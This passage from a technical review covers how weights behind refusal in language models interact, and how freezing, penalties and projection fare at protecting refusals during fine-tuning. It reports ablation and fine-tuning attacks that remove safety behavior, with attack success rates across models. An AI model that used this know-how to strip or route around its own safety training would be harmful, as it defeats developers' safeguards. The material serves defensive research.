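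Finally, removing weights doesn't show what they compute. In the serial pair, removing the weight that recognizes harm has the same result as removing the one that produces the refusal, so telling them apart requires measuring more than refusals, such as testing related abilities separately. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights behind harmful answers, the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the dangers. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that the removal had disrupted the models' ability to write them but left the underlying knowledge in place.

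## Measuring interactions between weights

A score for a single weight estimates the effect of changing that weight while the rest of the network stays the same. Pruning and fine-tuning change many weights at once. The combined effect of these changes can be very different from the sum of their separate effects, and that difference is the interaction between the weights.

### Individual terms and cross terms

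The second-order expansion of the loss separates the two:

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ (gᵢδᵢ + ½hᵢᵢδᵢ²) + Σᵢ<ⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

The first sum contains the individual terms, which a researcher could measure by changing one weight at a time. The second sum contains the cross terms, one for each pair of weights.

Cross terms can each be tiny and still dominate the change in loss, because there are so many pairs of weights. Suppose 1,000 weights are at a minimum of the loss, where the slopes are zero, and each is raised by one unit. If every diagonal entry of the Hessian is 0.000001 and every off-diagonal entry is a hundredth of that, the individual terms add up to 1,000 × ½ × 0.000001 = 0.0005. The 499,500 pairs contribute 0.00000001 each, or about 0.005 in total. Someone who measured every weight separately, without error, would predict only about one eleventh of the rise in loss.

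In this example, the cross terms for n weights add up to (n − 1)/100 times the sum of the individual terms, so the two sums are equal at 101 weights. For seven million weights, or 0.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the sums would be equal if each off-diagonal entry were one seven-millionth of a diagonal one.

The cross terms add up in this example because they all have the same sign. If half of the weights rise by one unit and the other half fall by one unit, the cross terms nearly cancel and total −0.000005, which is 1% of the individual terms. Under independent random noise, they average zero. Tests that add noise to the selected weights, like those of Qi and colleagues, therefore reveal little about pairwise effects, even though a coordinated change can produce those effects at full size.

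### Joint removal in the toy functions

In a removal test, the interaction between two weights is the drop in refusal from removing both, minus the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. The table includes a third function for comparison, in which each weight contributes half of the refusal.

| | Redundant pair, a + b − ab | Serial pair, ab | Additive pair, (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after removing a | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
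| Fall after removing b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the separate falls | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fall after removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding the weights' individual effects misses the redundant pair's fall entirely and counts the serial pair's fall twice. The sign of the interaction distinguishes redundancy from mutual dependence, which the Sobol indices over [0, 1] could not do.

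The redundant pair can also be written as a + (1 − a)b. In this form, b looks like a backup that contributes nothing while a is at full strength and takes over as a weakens. The function is the same, so finding out whether a and b always do the same job or one compensates for the loss of the other requires measurements inside the network, not just changing the weights and watching for refusals.

The interaction also depends on how researchers measure the behavior. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 6 and each of two weights contributes 4. Removing one leaves 2 and removing both leaves −2, so the effects add up exactly. But the corresponding probabilities of refusal are 0.998, 0.881 and 0.119. Removing either weight alone lowers the probability by 0.12, while removing both lowers it by 0.88, so the weights look strongly redundant.

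Binary measures, such as the attack success rate, can have the same problem. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed a group of 21 attention heads from Qwen-VL 7B, a model that accepts images. In 85.5% of the cases where this changed the model's answer, removing any one head alone did not. The figure was 35.3% for the corresponding heads in PaliGemma 3B. Single removals still reduced the margin behind the answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so part of the apparent redundancy may come from small effects that add up until the answer changes.

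### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. They were surprised that this happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so favors networks with backups.

This is usually called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete, but it varied widely from token to token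 and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, which divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the division scales up what remains. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text, the activations shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. Replacing the output with zero shrank them on all of those tokens.

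The best-known backups are in the GPT-2 small circuit that works out which of two people received something. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that normally write the correct name. The model's margin in favor of that name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held those eight heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

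Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such heads are counterweights that oppose another component all the time, rather than backups that switch on when it is removed. Suppose one component contributes 1 to the output and a counterweight subtracts 0.6 times that contribution, leaving 0.4. Removing the first component also removes the opposition, so the output falls by 0.4 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda's measure would count this as a self-repair of 0.6, although no other component has taken over the removed component's role.

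To tell the two explanations apart, Ahmad and colleagues changed the main component's signal in steps instead of deleting it. The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight's should change linearly. They tested four models on judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded measurably, and 52 of those behaved as counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). These proportions don't apply to whole networks, because the team selected components whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small's circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also behaved as counterweights.

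On either explanation, the effect of removing one component understates what it contributes. Scores that use absolute values would also rank a counterweight to refusal among the most important weights for safety, even though removing it would strengthen refusal.

Redundancy can also exist without repair. Chen, Jin and colleagues, who found two nearly separate circuits for the same task in GPT-2, also found a circuit with only three edges. When they excluded any one of those edges, a new search still found a circuit that worked well. They see these alternatives as part of the model's normal operation, not as a response to damage.

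### Evidence of redundancy in refusal

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked directly for redundancy in refusal in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, to find features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B whose joint suppression ended refusals. About two-thirds of these features (1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama) were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter. Yet when the team suppressed only the active features, refusals returned on many prompts. The researchers conclude that the inactive features are redundant and switch on when the others are suppressed.

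Another of their findings makes it doubtful that these features are a reserve safety mechanism. In Llama, 74% of the features became active on system tokens, nearly always on the marker that opens every text. The model reads from left to right, so its activations at that marker can't depend on whether the request is harmful. Suppressing the other features may instead have put the network in an unusual state that happens to affect refusal later on. The features are also unstable, since autoencoders trained with different seeds share only about 30% of them.

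Prakash and colleagues also trained a factorization machine, a classifier with a term for every pair of features, to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Features found with it ended refusals on many more prompts than features found with a linear classifier. The researchers take this as evidence that refusal features interact. But they chose the factorization machine's features for their similarity to ones already known to matter, an advantage the linear classifier didn't have.

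Other tests on refusal don't settle whether model components interact. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) zeroed each of a small model's 336 attention heads in turn, and refusals did not fall. The heads may be redundant, or refusal may depend mainly on the MLPs, which the paper did not test. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed 250 refusal-related features together from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%, while removing random features had no effect. Showing whether the refusal-related features interact would require comparing this drop with the effects of removing each one separately.

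### Methods for detecting interactions

An evaluation in the table is one run through the whole scoring dataset.

| Method | Cost for 10,000 weights | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every pair | About 50 million evaluations | Interactions among three or more weights |
| Remove a group and compare with single removals | About 10,000 evaluations | Opposite interactions that cancel |
| Remove each weight, then restore each alone | About 20,000 evaluations | Which weights interact with each other |
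| Remove a known set, then test the others again | About 20,000 evaluations | Backups for weights outside that set |
| Total minus first-order Sobol index | About 10 million evaluations with N = 1,000 | The sign of the interaction and the weights involved |
| Shapley interaction values, approximated | Perhaps 0.3 to 1 million evaluations | Interactions that leave no trace in smaller groups |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | A matrix with 100 million entries | Effects of large changes |
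| Re-score after each removal | One scoring pass per removal | Redundant weights, if the method never removes one of them |

Even 50 million evaluations of pairs would not find every interaction, because some appear only in larger groups. Suppose three checks can each block a harmful request, so that refusal is f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), where a, b and c are 1 if the check is present and 0 if it is removed. Removing any one or two checks changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but removing all three ends refusal.

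Averaging over prompts can hide interactions as well. Two weights that are redundant on half of the prompts and mutually necessary (synergistic) on the other half have an average interaction of zero. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore gives each pair two numbers, one for redundancy and one for synergy. In the GPT-2 circuit, several heads that looked almost irrelevant when tested alone had substantial synergy with others.

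Group removal needs far fewer evaluations, but it measures only the combined effect of all the interactions in the group, and these can cancel out. If a group consists of both toy pairs, the separate falls add up to 2 and the joint fall is also 2, so the group looks additive. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, removed the top ten attention heads together. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the single effects for one form of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. The ratio of 0.96 need not mean that the heads work independently. For that form, the paper identifies three heads that can substitute for one another.

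Chen, Yang and colleagues classify edges by testing the effects of removing and restoring them. Edges that matter only when removed belong to AND gates, those that matter only when restored belong to OR gates, and those that matter in both tests contribute additively. They checked the result in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing a second edge from an AND gate made little further difference, while removing just one from an OR gate had little effect. However, if one test keeps many more edges than the other, the method misclassifies some additive edges. Applying it to safety weights would also require a reference model to restore them in, such as the model before safety tuning.

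In **conditional removal**, Gong and colleagues first remove a known set of components, then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining component. They prove that the change in effect equals the sum of the interactions of every order between that component and the removed set. In the example with three checks, removing c alone has no effect, but removing it after a and b ends refusal.

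In GPT-2 small, this growth ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the method finds backups only for the components a researcher chooses to remove. The method also agreed much less with measured repair across a wider set of mechanisms, where the average rank correlation was 0.12.

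A weight's total Sobol index minus its first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from its interactions with other weights. This share is 1/7 for each weight in both toy pairs over [0, 1]. Estimating it requires pick-freeze sampling, because given-data estimation is so far practical mainly for first-order indices.

A Shapley interaction value averages the interaction between two or more components over the possible combinations of the others. Exact calculation becomes infeasible at around 20 components. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) approximate these values by switching off random subsets of components, training decision trees to predict the model's output, and extracting the interactions from the trees. For 100 components, their method needs about a tenth of the roughly 20,000 evaluations that an earlier method needed. It assumes that large groups of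 components interact mainly where their smaller subgroups also do, which held for over 80% of the strongest interactions they checked. They used it to prune attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and could remove more heads than with a method that ignores interactions. The table's figure extrapolates their sampling rule well beyond the few hundred components they tested. Sampling random subsets also means switching off about half of the components at a time, and few language models would still work if those components were weights from all over the network.

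**Optimal Brain Surgeon.** Hassibi and Stork designed their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, to remove a weight and adjust all the others to limit the damage. The estimated rise in loss is

wᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Suppose two weights are both 1, the diagonal entries of their Hessian are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage predicts a rise of 0.5 from removing either weight. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the remaining weight from 1 to 1.9 and predicts a rise of only 0.095. Removing both costs 1.9, nearly twice the sum of the single removals without adjustment.

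Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in every problem they studied. In a nine-weight network for exclusive-or, a task where the output is 1 only if the two inputs differ, only their method removed the right weight every time. But its score measures how well the network could do without a weight after the other weights are adjusted, so the current network may still use a weight with a low score.

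The method fails on both toy functions. Hassibi and Stork approximate the Hessian with products of slopes, which are all zero for the redundant pair. For the serial pair, the approximation predicts that doubling b makes up for removing a, but f = 0 × 2 is still 0. The prediction is reliable only for changes small enough that the slopes stay roughly constant.

Computing the inverse Hessian takes time proportional to the number of examples times the square of the number of weights. This is feasible for 10,000 preselected weights but not for a whole language model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits its Hessian to the weights of a LoRA update and approximates the inverse. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024) deletes the fine-tuning changes it classifies as unsafe, then applies Optimal Brain Surgeon's adjustment to the remaining changes to preserve performance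 on the new task.

**Re-scoring.** Optimal Brain Surgeon recomputes its scores after every removal, and much simpler scores can be recomputed the same way. In the redundant pair, the slope for b is 1 − a, so it rises from 0 to 1 when a is removed. But a also scores zero at first, so nothing singles it out for removal. Removing weights in batches saves computation, but removing both members of a redundant pair in the same batch destroys the function before the scores are updated.

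A practical way to start with safety weights is to remove a set that another method has already found and compare slope-based scores before and after. This takes two scoring passes, regardless of the number of weights. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that this comparison identified backup heads almost as well as removing each head individually. The iterative search by Li, Zhang and colleagues suggests that re-scoring can also find backups for refusal.

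## Protecting high-scoring weights during fine-tuning

A developer who has found weights that matter for refusal can try to protect them during later fine-tuning, mainly by freezing them, penalizing changes to them, or removing the dangerous part of each update. These methods only work if whoever runs the training applies them. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can use them on its customers' jobs, but someone who has downloaded a model can leave them out.

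### What each method assumes

Freezing weights preserves refusal only if the frozen set includes every weight that refusal needs. In the serial pair f = ab, freezing a at 1 doesn't stop f from falling to 0 if fine-tuning lowers b to 0.

Freezing both weights blocks that route but leaves others open. Suppose the network has a third weight, c, so that f = ab(1 − c), and c is 0 after safety training. Fine-tuning can then override the refusal by raising c to 1. SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the weight's own value, so c scores 0 and is not frozen. The Fisher information gives c a nonzero score because the slope of f with respect to c is −1.

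Fisher-weighted penalties, such as the one in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), rest on the assumptions that scores computed before training remain accurate and that a high score means refusal is fragile. The second assumption fails for confident refusals. Suppose fine-tuning pushes b down from 1 with a constant slope of 0.5, and the penalty strength λ is 1. Then b stops falling when the penalty's pull, F(1 − b), reaches 0.5, where F is the Fisher score of b.

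| Decisiveness, k | Fisher score of b | Where b settles | Probability of refusal before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.70 | 88% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 99% | 7% |

The more confident model loses nearly all its refusals because it started with a lower Fisher score. In the redundant pair, both Fisher scores are 0, so the penalty does not limit changes to either one.

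Projection removes the part of each update that lies along sensitive directions and keeps the rest. It works only if the developer knows those directions and they stay the same during training. At the start, the serial pair's only sensitive direction is (1, 1), so projection allows only moves along (1, −1). Small moves are nearly harmless, but after a full unit, a is 2, b is 0 and refusal is gone, even though projection allowed every step. If the developer recalculated the sensitive direction after each tiny step, a would grow by the same factor that b shrank, and f would stay at 1.

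Some defenses use the alignment update (safety-tuned weights minus base weights) as a reference direction. Safe LoRA projects a finished LoRA update onto this direction. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead penalize any movement orthogonal to it during training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, mostly news classification with 10% harmful data mixed in. Ordinary fine-tuning left 17.6% of answers to harmful requests unsafe, compared with 5.6% for Safe LoRA and 4.0% for AsFT. AsFT also matched ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy of 84.3%, while Safe LoRA's was 81.2%.

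These are good results, but the explanation for them is less certain. Moving backward along the alignment direction eventually returns the model to its base version, and AsFT does not penalize this movement. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the main directions of the alignment update amplify harmful learning. AsFT may work partly because it limits movement in general. If the alignment update covers only a few of the available directions, nearly all movement is orthogonal to it and is therefore penalized. Comparing AsFT with an equal penalty on all movement would test this, but Yang and colleagues did not include such a penalty among their six comparison methods.

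### When freezing failed

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. During training they froze the weights with the highest safety scores. The attack success rate was zero before fine-tuning, and the table gives the rate afterward.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
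| 0% | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing 10% of the weights did not help, even though that is over three times as many weights as were in the set whose removal had destroyed refusals. Freezing 67% helped substantially after fine-tuning on 10 examples but hardly at all after 100. The test used 100 harmful prompts, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.89 is only five prompts, which could be due to chance.

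Wei and colleagues think that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the frozen weights, as weight c does in the toy example. About 2.2 billion weights could still change and could have formed such pathways, but they did not look for them. They also did not freeze random weights for comparison, so the improvement after 10 examples might come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones were frozen.

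### When freezing helped

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They scored whole neurons and channels by multiplying how much their activations vary across a dataset by the squared size of the weights that read those activations. They then ranked these units by safety score minus utility score. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3% of units seemed to serve safety alone, and about 71% served both safety and utility.

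The researchers froze the safety units plus the top 6% of shared units, and then the safety units plus all the shared units. They trained these models for twice as many epochs, so that the final training loss was no higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The protection therefore can't come from the models learning the new task less well. Freezing made little difference to performance on ten ordinary benchmarks.

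Li and Kim also tested two sets of weights from other work. The first is SafeLayer's run of layers, which are layers 6 to 14 in this model. The second, from Zhao and colleagues, contains safety neurons that do not overlap with the "foundation neurons" a model uses on Wikipedia text. The table compares these results with those of Wei and colleagues. All the results are based on AdvBench prompts, with refusals counted by keyword.

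| Experiment | Frozen | Attack success, nothing frozen | Attack success, with freezing | Share of the rise prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 10 examples | 67% | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| Wei and colleagues, 100 examples | 67% | 94% | 89% | 5% |
| Li and Kim, Llama-2, Alpaca | about 7% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 46% |
| Li and Kim, Llama-2, Alpaca | about 72% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 63% |
| SafeLayer's layers, same training | 28% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 28% |
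| Zhao and colleagues' neurons, same training | 0.4% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 2% |
| Li and Kim, Llama-3, Dolly | about 7%, plus the first 12 layers | 61.2% | 51.4% | 16% |
| Li and Kim, Llama-3, Dolly | about 87%, plus the first 12 layers | 61.2% | 40.6% | 35% |

With no weights frozen, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca data raised attack success to 94% in one study and 5.3% in the other. The training recipes must have differed in some way that affects attack success far more than the choice of frozen weights does. The difference could be in learning rate, number of steps or prompt format.

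Freezing generally prevented a larger share of the damage when the damage was mild. This suggests that freezing slows the loss of refusals but enough training overcomes it, in which case the studies agree more than their conclusions imply. Part of the pattern is an artifact, because attack success can't exceed 100%. A model with 94% attack success may have changed much more than was needed to remove its refusals, so freezing could reduce that change considerably without preserving many refusals.

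The effect of freezing also depends on the model and the judge. Freezing protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct less than Llama-2, even when both were fine-tuned on the same Alpaca data. On HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful requests, freezing the smaller set prevented 18% of the rise in seriously harmful answers for Llama-3, compared with 56% for Llama-2, with GPT-4 judging both. The 0.4% set from Zhao and colleagues, which did almost nothing on AdvBench, reduced unsafe answers on HEx-PHI from 18.4% to 13.3%.

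Li and Kim argue that their protection comes from finding the right units, because LoRA and two other methods that train few parameters damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did. But those methods add new parameters or change the weights in a restricted way, so they are poor substitutes for a control that freezes a random 72% of the units. Li and Kim also took the Alpaca figures for these methods from an earlier paper.

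### Strengthening neurons before fine-tuning

In their method, RSN-Tune, Zhao and colleagues first train the model on refusals, changing only the safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons. They then fine-tune it on the downstream task without freezing anything. They hope that ordinary tasks will mostly change the foundation neurons and leave the strengthened safety neurons alone.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are attack success rates after fine-tuning, with the original model's rate in the first column.

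| Model | Before fine-tuning | No preparation | All safety neurons strengthened first | Only non-overlapping ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

Accuracy in mathematics was about the same in every case. The last two columns can be compared directly because both models had extra refusal training and differed only in which neurons were strengthened. Strengthening every safety neuron barely helped, even though that set includes all the non-overlapping ones. This supports the idea that overlap with general-purpose neurons makes safety vulnerable, but it doesn't support freezing as such. A quarter of attacks on Llama-2 still succeeded, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a shortage of safety neurons that don't overlap.

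### Freezing matched layers instead

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) includes the missing control, which is to freeze an equally large part of the network that is not supposed to matter. It compares freezing SafeLayer's published layers with freezing the same number of other layers during full fine-tuning on harmful requests with harmful answers.

After the attack, Gemma-2B refused 1% to 9% of harmful requests, depending on the random seed. It refused 12% to 19% with the safety layers frozen and 4% to 15% with the matched layers frozen. For one of the three seeds, freezing the matched layers worked better. Much of the small benefit in this model could therefore come from freezing any block of that size.

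In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the safety layers did not restore refusals, but it did reduce the share of answers that Llama Guard judged unsafe. Freezing the matched layers did not reduce that share, so the location of the frozen layers had some effect. The weights that remained trainable moved further on average than when nothing was frozen, as expected if training compensates for the frozen layers by changing the rest more.

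This test is harsher than the original SafeLayer tests, which used ordinary instructions or data with a hidden backdoor for fine-tuning. Here, every example taught the model to comply with harmful requests. SafeLayer may still help a developer whose customers have no bad intentions.

### Why a safe direction may not stay safe

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why protection that works at the start of training can fail later. The theory concerns the directions in which weights move, so it applies most directly to projection.

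The analysis starts with the sensitive subspace, which is spanned by the d leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix for refusal. An update in a random direction would have about d/n of its squared length in this subspace, where n is the number of weights. With 100 sensitive directions and seven billion weights, that is about one part in 70 million. Random updates should therefore leave refusals intact, but fine-tuning on harmless data often breaks them.

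If the first update points partly into the sensitive subspace, the model's drift into that subspace grows in proportion to the training time t. Damage grows with the square of the drift, so doubling the training time quadruples the damage. The theory mainly concerns the other case, where the first update is almost orthogonal to the subspace and a projection would remove almost nothing.

Even then, the path can bend. Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H for its Hessian. If training follows the gradient continuously, the weights move by approximately

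−t g + ½t² Hg.

The first term is the initial direction. The second comes from the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, which changes the gradient as the model moves. Hg can point into the sensitive subspace even when g doesn't. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling and write γ for its minimum strength, after weighting each direction by the square root of its Fisher eigenvalue. The drift, weighted in the same way, is then at least about ½γt². Squaring it and halving the result gives

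damage ≥ about γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the early training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. A safety test early in training could therefore show almost no damage shortly before the refusal rate drops sharply.

Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable when a few directions hold nearly all the sensitivity, the first update avoids those directions, and γ is above zero. The proof doesn't quite support this, because it leaves out terms that may shrink only as fast as t³. For very small t, such terms would be larger than the predicted damage, which is of order t⁴, and could cancel it.

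The serial pair, an example that is not in their paper, shows that they can. Two fine-tuning runs both start in the direction (1, −1), at right angles to the sensitive direction. The first follows the straight path a = 1 + t and b = 1 − t. The second follows the curved path a = eᵗ and b = e⁻ᵗ, which gradient descent takes on the loss (b² − a²)/2. The drift is the change in a + b, which is zero as long as the model stays out of the original sensitive subspace.

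| t | Straight path: drift | Straight path: refusal | Bent path: drift | Bent path: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.040 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.162 | 1 |

The bent path meets all three conditions, and its drift quadruples whenever t doubles, as the theory predicts. But refusal never changes, because ab stays at 1. The straight path has no curvature coupling and never enters the original subspace, yet it weakens refusal, and the damage, measured as a KL divergence, grows as t⁴. This happens because the sensitive direction rotates as a and b change, and the bent path turns so that it avoids that direction.

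In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow for rotation and add the condition that curvature coupling must outweigh it. The bent path violates this condition. It is unknown whether real fine-tuning satisfies it, because they could not measure curvature coupling in a language model, a computation they describe as prohibitive. Their result is also local, so it can't be used to predict how much damage a long training run will do. The warning that a projection calculated once can become outdated still holds, and the straight path illustrates it just as well as their argument does.

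### The overlap score

Their experiments test a simpler idea. Before fine-tuning, they compressed the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers and computed a Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers. After fine-tuning, they compressed the change in weights the same way and calculated an overlap score, which is the quadratic form in the KL expansion without the factor of ½. A high score means that the weights moved in directions to which safe answers were originally sensitive.

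They also found that a few eigenvalues dominate the Fisher matrix, as the theory requires. This is partly a result of how the matrix was built, because a matrix made from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096.

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the seven datasets into harmless and damaging ones. For instance, the three ordinary datasets raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77 on a five-point scale, while the other four raised it to at least 3.65. The clear exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for their tendency to break safety. It raised harmfulness to 3.70, but its overlap score was similar to those of the ordinary datasets.

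In Qwen3-1.7B, the groups were less distinct. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which count as an ordinary dataset, raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.68 for the selected Alpaca examples. Separating the datasets by label is therefore easier than predicting how much each will raise harmfulness.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness in either model. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't cover, or that curvature matters more when updates are restricted. Either would be a problem for a fixed safety score, because LoRA is a very common way to fine-tune. Computing the score also requires the finished weight change, so researchers can use it to flag a model after training but not to determine in advance whether a dataset is safe.

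### Damage in the last layers

To find where sensitivity changes during training, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, recomputed the Fisher matrix after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples. For each block of weights they measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of its empirical Fisher matrix. Extra safety training had reduced sharpness on refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning reduced it further in the middle layers but increased it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP output matrix, where sharpness on science questions increased by a factor of only 1.2.

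They conclude that the model still represents harmful requests as harmful, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns this information into a refusal. Their readings of intermediate layers fit this account. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still rises through the network, but the signal for compliance rises earlier and ends higher.

Two parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. The empirical Fisher is small when a model refuses confidently, so a loss of confidence can raise it without any change in how refusal works. In the serial pair, lowering k from 10 to 4 raises it about 50-fold. Lost confidence could therefore explain much of the size of the increase, though not why it occurs in the last layers while the middle ones become flatter. The team also copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one, layer by layer, and found that the last layer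 restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. But only a normalization step and the conversion to word scores come after that layer, so copying its output is almost the same as copying the answer and would probably restore the margin wherever the damage was.

Guo, Chen and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, an optimizer that favors flat regions of the loss. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 6.2% for the released model and 0% for a version with 10,000 additional refusal examples.

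| Method | Released model, 100 examples | Released model, 5,000 examples | Extra safety training, 100 examples | Extra safety training, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

LoRA's advantage is very large after 100 examples but shrinks with more data. Testing only the short run would have made LoRA look like a reliable defense. The results also contradict Li and Kim's finding that LoRA harms safety more than full fine-tuning, which is another sign that the outcome depends heavily on the training setup. Full fine-tuning was harsh here, lowering the released model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

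Choosing safer training data helped only partly. In a version with 256 extra safety examples, fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples led to an attack success rate of 83.0%, compared with 54.2% for examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety by one measure. With a second selection method, the supposedly safer examples did more damage than random ones in one of the three versions. This is consistent with Springer and colleagues' warning about defenses based only on the first update.

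Safety was much easier to restore after fine-tuning than to protect during it. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate down to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Even without retraining, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model what is harmful, so most of that knowledge had probably survived fine-tuning. However, a model that refuses everything would also reach 0%, and the general benchmarks reported for the repaired models might not detect refusals of harmless requests.

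### Checking a protection claim

To show that freezing certain weights protects a model, researchers should compare it with freezing matched random weights, or the same number of other layers if the method freezes whole layers. Training should continue until both models perform equally well on the new task. Several random sets are better than one because the results for Gemma-2B varied so much between seeds. The unprotected model must also lose enough refusals for any protection to be detectable. A drop from 5.3% to 3.0% on a few hundred prompts is a weak test.

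Developers should repeat the scoring during fine-tuning. In the example with f = ab(1 − c), weight times slope for c starts at 0 and reaches 0.2 once fine-tuning has raised c to 0.2, so a second scoring would detect the change. Freezing c at that point would keep refusal at 0.8 but not restore it to 1. Developers therefore need to save earlier versions of the model and return to one when new weights enter the top of the ranking.

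How often to re-score depends on how quickly the model can stop refusing harmful requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues used 100 examples, five epochs and batches of 20, which comes to 25 training steps. Scoring 128 prompts every five steps would catch a change during such a run, but would more than double the computation. In a longer training run, scoring them every 50 steps would add about 13%. Asking the model some harmful questions at the same intervals also helps, because it doesn't depend on any score being right.

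The final test of whether refusals survived fine-tuning has to be the model's behavior, because unchanged weights and a low overlap score are not evidence that they did. The test needs the same prompts and utility checks as a removal test, and it should cover training runs at least as long as users' own.

Developers who control the whole process can instead fine-tune normally, train on 50 refusals afterward and test the result. Freezing and projection are more complex, so they are worth using only if they preserve more refusals than this approach, or preserve the same number with less harm to the new task.
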